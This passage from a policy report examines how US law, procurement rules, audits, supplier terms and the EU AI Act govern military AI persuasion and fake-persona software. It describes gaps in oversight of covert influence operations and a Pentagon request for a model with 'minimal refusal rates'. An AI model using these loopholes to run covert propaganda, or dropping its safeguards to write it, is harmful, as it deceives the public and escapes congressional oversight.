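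Supporters also make a broader case for controlling AI. Cremean (2026) notes that adversaries can use American AI to build their own military and economic power. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reported that before the 2025 rule, some Biden officials privately argued that AI's security risks outweighed the costs of controls. CEPA mentioned deepfakes among the dangers.

Persuasion tools are hard to define for export control. A control-list entry for software that runs many accounts would cover software that every large advertising agency uses. The US Air Force's 2010 specification is a better starting point, because it required both consistent life histories for the accounts and concealment from sophisticated adversaries. But undercover police and researchers who study extremist forums may want the same features. Officials could add the buyer's purpose to the definition, though buyers can lie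 about it.

Open models weaken any control meant to keep AI models' writing ability from foreign buyers. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that a developer cannot recall an open model after its release and that users can remove its safeguards. Foreign models are also easy to find. The day after Commerce's letter to Anthropic, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model and advertised that anyone could use it across borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser think American restrictions push customers towards such models. Their argument is stronger for general models, which have many suppliers, than for a finished persona system with trained staff.

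Some US officials have also suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged copying from American ones, according to Tech Policy Press. Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table" and that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations opposed broad limits. This dispute is mostly about competition and security risks other than persuasion. Just Security says that export controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are but do little about domestic misuse.

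Copying also weakens controls on the rest of the system. One engineer built the Army's Ghost Machine in about six weeks from available parts, so a buyer who was denied a licence for a simple tool could soon build a substitute. Recorded conversations that show which arguments changed people's minds would take longer to collect. Controls on that data might therefore stay effective for longer than controls on the software, but a state can collect its own data at little cost.

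Free speech is the most serious legal objection to export controls in the United States. In a 2000 case about export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Restricting the export of software because it writes political messages would be harder to defend than restricting software that breaks into computers. The Berman Amendment limits sanctions by barring the president from using emergency economic powers to block "informational materials".

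When the Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law in January 2025, it relied on the risk that China would collect Americans' data. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that the court was right not to endorse the government's other argument, about covert manipulation of content. A control based on secret profiling would therefore be easier to defend in court than one based on persuasion, although critics of these systems fear secret persuasion most.

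Even a well-written export control would not cover the purchases that began this debate. US Central Command bought persona software from Ntrepid, an American company, so the sale itself was not an export.

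## Procurement rules, legal mandates and suppliers' terms

An agency that buys persuasion software domestically needs no export licence, but it must obey its country's laws on spending, secrecy and propaganda. American law is strict about influence aimed at Americans but fairly permissive about influence aimed at foreigners. It also regulates influence campaigns much more closely than the software bought to run them.

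### Covert action and military operations

The United States has two sets of rules for secret influence abroad. The older set governs covert action, which the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* defines as activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the American role. The president must first find in writing that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The president must normally also report the action to the congressional intelligence committees before it begins.

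The legal definition of covert action excludes "traditional" military activities, and it was open to dispute whether a secret social media campaign in peacetime was one. Congress settled the matter in December 2019, in section 1631 of the 2020 defence act. It affirmed that the defence secretary may conduct clandestine operations "in the information environment" to defend the United States, its allies and its interests, including influence operations in places where there is no fighting. It also declared that these operations count as traditional military activities, so they don't need a presidential finding. *Covert Military Information Operations and the New NDAA* (Chesney, 2019) notes that the act does not specify how serious a threat to American "interests" has to be. The secret campaign against Chinese vaccines began in 2020, but it is unclear whether officials relied on the new provision.

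An operation's legal label also determines which congressional committees are told about it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*, Congress wrote these definitions partly to settle which committees have oversight. The intelligence committees oversee covert action, while the armed services and appropriations committees receive quarterly briefings on clandestine military operations. Chesney thought Congress probably should have required faster notice of the most sensitive clandestine operations, as it already did for cyber operations.

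Since December 2022, section 398 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code has required the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 48 hours after a command starts to carry out a new military information support operations (MISO) plan or changes the scope of an existing one. The notice must describe the audience, objectives, methods, staff, cost and desired outcome. The committees also receive an annual report on every plan.

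This is a lot of information, but the committees receive it after the campaign has begun, and the public does not see it. The law also does not define a change of scope. If a command replaced a campaign's human writers with AI agents but kept the same audience and objectives, its lawyers might conclude that no new notice is necessary.

### When Americans see the messages

The same 2019 act created the Principal Information Operations Advisor, a senior official who oversees the Pentagon's information operations, including the development of technology for them. GAO had already found that the under secretary for policy had not carried out some of his oversight duties and had handed them to an official who mainly dealt with special operations and terrorism.

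Section 397, the U.S. Code's *Principal Information Operations Advisor* provision, requires the adviser to set standards for when, if ever, the military acknowledges an operation. The adviser must also run a "rigorous risk management process" to reduce the chance that Americans see material meant only for foreigners, which suggests Congress expected some of it to reach them.

Several other laws restrict influence aimed at Americans. The table includes the Pentagon's propaganda ban (U.S. Code, *Prohibition on use of funds for publicity or propaganda purposes*) and a government-wide ban, which Protect Democracy's *There Are No Federal Funds for Propaganda* (2026) explains.

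| Rule | What it forbids | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Covert action law | Covert action intended to influence US politics, public opinion, policies or media | Messages that reach Americans without that intent, and military operations outside the definition |
| Section 398, on MISO | Clandestine MISO designed to influence US politics or policies, Americans' opinions, or American media for Americans | Foreign campaigns that Americans happen to see, and operations that acknowledge their source |
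| Section 2241a, on defence money | Unauthorised publicity or propaganda "within the United States" | Whether a foreign campaign that Americans read online is "within" the country |
| Section 718, on all federal money | The same, including work by private contractors | The same question, and whether Congress will renew the ban in later spending acts |

Most of these gaps come from the words "intended", "designed" and "within". Congress has banned domestic propaganda in spending acts since 1951, when leaflets dropped abroad usually stayed there, but a post on X can reach Iranian and American readers at the same time. If a false persona writes in English for foreign readers and an American newspaper quotes it, none of the bans clearly applies unless officials planned that. Evidence of what they planned would probably be classified.

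Automation makes intent harder to establish. Special Operations Command wanted software that would reply to posts in real time. Such a program might argue with an American who had joined a foreign conversation, even though no official had designed that reply or knew about it. The law does not specify whether setting the program's general aim is enough to establish officials' intent.

The domestic bans can work when an agency is plainly targeting Americans. GAO treats material as illegal covert propaganda if an agency or its contractor hides its own role in producing it. In 2015, GAO found that the Environmental Protection Agency had broken this rule with a social media campaign in which supporters posted a message without revealing that the agency had written it. In the 1980s, it found that a State Department office had broken the same rule in its campaign on Latin America. Protect Democracy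 says officials who knowingly spend money Congress has not provided can face up to two years in prison, but prosecutions under that law are practically unknown.

A House Armed Services Committee amendment for fiscal 2027 would replace "military information support operations" with "Psychological and Cognitive Warfare" in a list of special operations activities. Section 398 uses the older name for its ban and its notices. If Congress changed only the list, lawyers could dispute whether section 398 still applied to activities under the new name.

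### How the buying route affects oversight

None of these laws requires the Pentagon to tell Congress specifically that a unit has bought persona software or an audience simulator. Section 398 applies once there is a plan to use the tool. Before that, what outsiders can learn depends mostly on the type of purchase.

An ordinary contract leaves the most public evidence. Officials usually publish a notice and invite offers, and a losing firm can file a protest with GAO, which often reveals details of what the agency wanted. The 2010 persona notice became public through this process, which let reporters ask about the supplier and the price. A small purchase of an existing product leaves less evidence. The Marine Corps award for Argus shows a product name and a price, but not which audiences the unit intended to study.

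RAND found that prototype agreements speed up procurement but make it somewhat less transparent. GAO generally cannot hear a losing firm's complaint about who won. If officials chose the firm competitively and the prototype succeeds, they can also move to production without another competition. The only public description of an influence software product may therefore be the vague one written before anyone built it.

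The 2025 agreements with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic show how little outsiders may learn about such contracts. Each was worth up to $200 million, and their stated uses included logistics, intelligence and "warfighting". The Intercept had to sue for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). The government heavily redacted at least one of them, then could not say with confidence whether it was the signed version.

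A campaign run by a contractor can be hard to trace, because several companies may stand between the military command and the reader. DiResta found that General Dynamics Information Technology, a large defence contractor, was paying for Google advertisements for seven Pentagon-linked news sites. She could not find out which contract covered the work or who had approved it. The company's name was visible only because Google publishes a register of advertisers.

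### The 2022 review and later audits

In September 2022, Colin Kahl, the under secretary of defense for policy, ordered a review of clandestine influence work, a month after researchers exposed the network of fake accounts later linked to the Pentagon. Military commands had about a month to account in detail for their activities, according to The Washington Times (2022). DiResta describes a concern that fake personas could damage American credibility even when what they said was true.

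Pentagon spokesman Pat Ryder would not confirm that the accounts were the military's. In an AFP story carried by Malay Mail (2022), he said psychological operations were lawful and "as old as warfare itself", and that the military might sometimes want to give adversaries untrue information. The Pentagon did not publish the review's results. In 2024, Reuters reported, citing a person with direct knowledge of the review, that it had criticised a contractor for doing a poor job of hiding the accounts' origin and military leaders for not controlling their contractors enough.

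The DoD Office of Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, was already examining the centre where commands run their online campaigns. Special Operations Command pays for the centre, and teams from the regional commands work there. The office's *Management Advisory* (2022) reported in December that nine of the 17 actions needed to make the centre fully operational were incomplete. Nobody had written a handbook for online influence work. The office that was supposed to help write it had not been following the task and asked the auditors for a copy of the document assigning the work.

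The full evaluation followed in June 2023, nine months after Kahl ordered his review. In a published summary, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of U.S. Special Operations Command's Joint Military Information Support Operations* (2023) said that the centre had no standards for online operations and no means of enforcing any. It blamed two under secretaries' offices for providing too little policy and oversight. One recommendation was to set limits and quality checks for operations that do not name their source ("non-attributed" operations), the kind that had prompted Kahl's review. The under secretary for policy agreed but did not say what he would do, so the auditors listed the recommendation as unresolved.

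The DoD Office of Inspector General reported in March 2024 that the Army had not recruited, trained or kept enough people to meet growing demand for influence work. Such a shortage makes automation more attractive and leaves fewer people to check the software's output.

The most recent audit is more favourable. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of U.S. Africa Command Military Information Support Operations* (2025) examined three sets of messages and actions from fiscal 2024, each aimed at one audience, and found that the command had planned, run and measured them according to Pentagon guidance. Censors removed the report's other findings and the text of its recommendations before its release in February 2026, so the favourable finding is probably not the full assessment.

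The auditors also applied old rules. The main policy they used dated from 2016 and the joint doctrine from 2014, before generative AI and the 2022 review. In 2023 the inspector general recommended updating the policy, but that apparently had not happened by July 2025. The military had begun to require annual reviews of all ongoing operations, under guidance from October 2023. Africa Command's compliance suggests that its paperwork was in order, but it does not show that the rules are adequate for software that writes its own messages.

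Practice seems to have changed. DiResta describes news sites launched from 2023 that relied on advertising instead of false personas. They were less open than earlier sites about who was behind them, acknowledging US government funding but not naming Central Command. Among the users who questioned the sites' posts on X, she found only one who correctly identified the source. One site, BlueShift News, published in English. Because it disclosed its government funding, the operation is harder to call clandestine and may fall outside section 398's ban, even if many of its readers are American.

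### What the October 2026 buying guidance requires

A Pentagon memorandum of 20 October 2026 sets conditions for buying language models. It went to Special Operations Command as well as the services, but it concerns political bias. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the memorandum carries out President Trump's order against "woke AI", which requires models to be truthful when users seek facts, admit uncertainty and avoid ideological bias. Officials must obtain enough information from the supplier to judge whether a model complies, and the memorandum includes standard wording for solicitations and contracts.

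These requirements concern the answers a model gives its user. An officer who asks for the population of Manila should get an accurate answer, but the truthfulness rule hardly applies if he asks for 50 posts by imaginary residents of the city, because he is not seeking facts. The neutrality rule also exempts partisan judgments that the user requests. As Harper describes it, the guidance does not require persuasiveness tests for models, labels on their output or human approval of their messages.

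The memorandum could indirectly help influence units. Many of them buy finished products from small contractors, and the public descriptions of Argus do not identify the models it uses. A unit that has to ask for documentation may learn which model it is buying and what limits the developer put on it. Harper notes, however, that contractors further removed from the developer are expected to provide less information under the memorandum.

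### Suppliers' terms

AI companies' public rules are in some ways stricter about influence campaigns than American law. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 ban deceit, impersonation and interference in foreign elections. They also ban national security and intelligence uses unless the company reviews and approves them, so a government can get permission for work that an ordinary customer cannot do. In 2024 Anthropic announced that selected agencies could use its models to analyse foreign intelligence, but its ban on disinformation campaigns still applied to them.

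In November 2024, Meta allowed US defence and intelligence agencies and their contractors to use its Llama models, despite its general ban on military use. Anyone can download these models, so Meta cannot see what an agency does with them. Even a company that runs its own model may see little of how it is used on a classified network. In that case, the company cannot catch misuse as OpenAI has done with ChatGPT, and has to rely largely on the customer's assurances.

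A company can also build limits into the model by training it to refuse some requests. The Pentagon evidently wanted fewer refusals. An expanded version of OpenAI's 2025 agreement, which Biddle obtained, calls for a custom model with "minimal refusal rates".

Whether OpenAI accepted the clause is disputed. OpenAI says it rejected the language and that the Pentagon agreed to remove it. However, The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing marked the document as a draft. A separate signed page shows that both sides agreed to a version with the same number, P00003, on 6 February 2026, but that version may not have contained the clause, because two drafts could have had the same number. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. The document is good evidence that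 the Pentagon wanted the clause, but much weaker evidence that the final contract included it.

Fewer refusals would probably make only a modest difference to influence work, because models seldom refuse to write ordinary propaganda. They would matter more for requests like the one ChatGPT declined from a Chinese operator, to write insults aimed at a Chinese dissident. They could also help with the most disturbing item on the Special Operations Command list, messages tailored to people who criticise the military's own messages.

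Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested whether a supplier can insist on limits. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

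Neither of Anthropic's two conditions concerned influence campaigns, so the courts did not consider a supplier's ban on propaganda. The case still shows that a supplier can refuse to sign but may face serious consequences. The California ruling protected the company's right to criticise the government, not a right to control what a customer does with its product. The appeals court's reasoning is less favourable to suppliers, because a company that keeps enough control to enforce its terms could look like a security risk for that reason. The military can also turn to another company or an open model. A supplier is therefore best able to insist on its terms when its model is much better than the alternatives, and the alternatives are already good at writing propaganda.

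### The European Union's exemption

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate clause covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

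A covert campaign to frighten people away from a vaccine might meet this test. A few thousand fake comments about electricity prices probably would not, because it would be hard to show that they caused any particular decision or significant harm.

Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The EU's member states insisted that national security remain their responsibility. An army's persona system can therefore be outside the act, even if it does what Article 5 forbids a company to do.

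The word "exclusively" narrows the exemption, so the act applies if a contractor sells the same system to an army and a political consultancy. It also applies if a buyer later moves a military system to civilian use. This could discourage some of the spillover that worries Briant, although trained staff can still move to civilian work. A European tax office could not easily claim the exemption for the commenting software that Chinese offices buy. A foreign ministry might try, because governments can define national security broadly.

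### Proposals for closer control

The simplest reform would be to disclose more purchases. Congress could require an annual public list of influence software, giving each product's supplier, price and general function, perhaps after a delay of a year or two. The main danger is that a foreign intelligence service could use a supplier's name to trace covert accounts or attack the company's computers. Officials might respond by moving the most sensitive purchases into secret contracts, where the public would learn less than it does now. But the list would not need to name operations or accounts, and the Air Force published far more detail in 2010. A delayed list that grouped the most sensitive purchases without naming their suppliers would avoid much of the risk and at least show whether spending was growing.

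Independent testing would give officials better evidence than a company's sales claims. The 2019 act required the Pentagon to designate a body to measure the effects of information operations, separate from the units that run them. A similar body could test software before a unit buys it. But a thorough test of persuasion produces records that could help to train a more persuasive system, which is partly why the UK AI Security Institute withholds most of its transcripts. Testers could avoid much of this problem by concentrating on accuracy, whether an outsider can hijack the program, and whether it stops when it encounters an American, since they can test these without making the software more persuasive.

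Congress could also ban particular features, such as tools for suppressing dissent or for profiling journalists and other critics. No publicly known contract pays for either, so the military would have little to give up. But officials can rename a feature or spread its parts across several products, and software that profiles a hostile propagandist can also profile a reporter. According to DiResta, Congress nominally cut off money for an earlier network of military news sites in 2014, but the sites reappeared under new names. A ban on a use, such as tailoring covert messages to foreign journalists, would be harder to evade by relabelling the software, but enforcing it would require access to the operation.

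A narrower change would amend section 398 so that handing the writing or posting of messages to software counts as a change of scope. The defence committees would then be told within 48 hours when a campaign became automated. They might overlook important notices among many about translation tools and drafting aids, so the amendment should apply only when software publishes messages without a person approving each one. The notices would still be secret, and the committees would have to be willing to object to a campaign that had already started.
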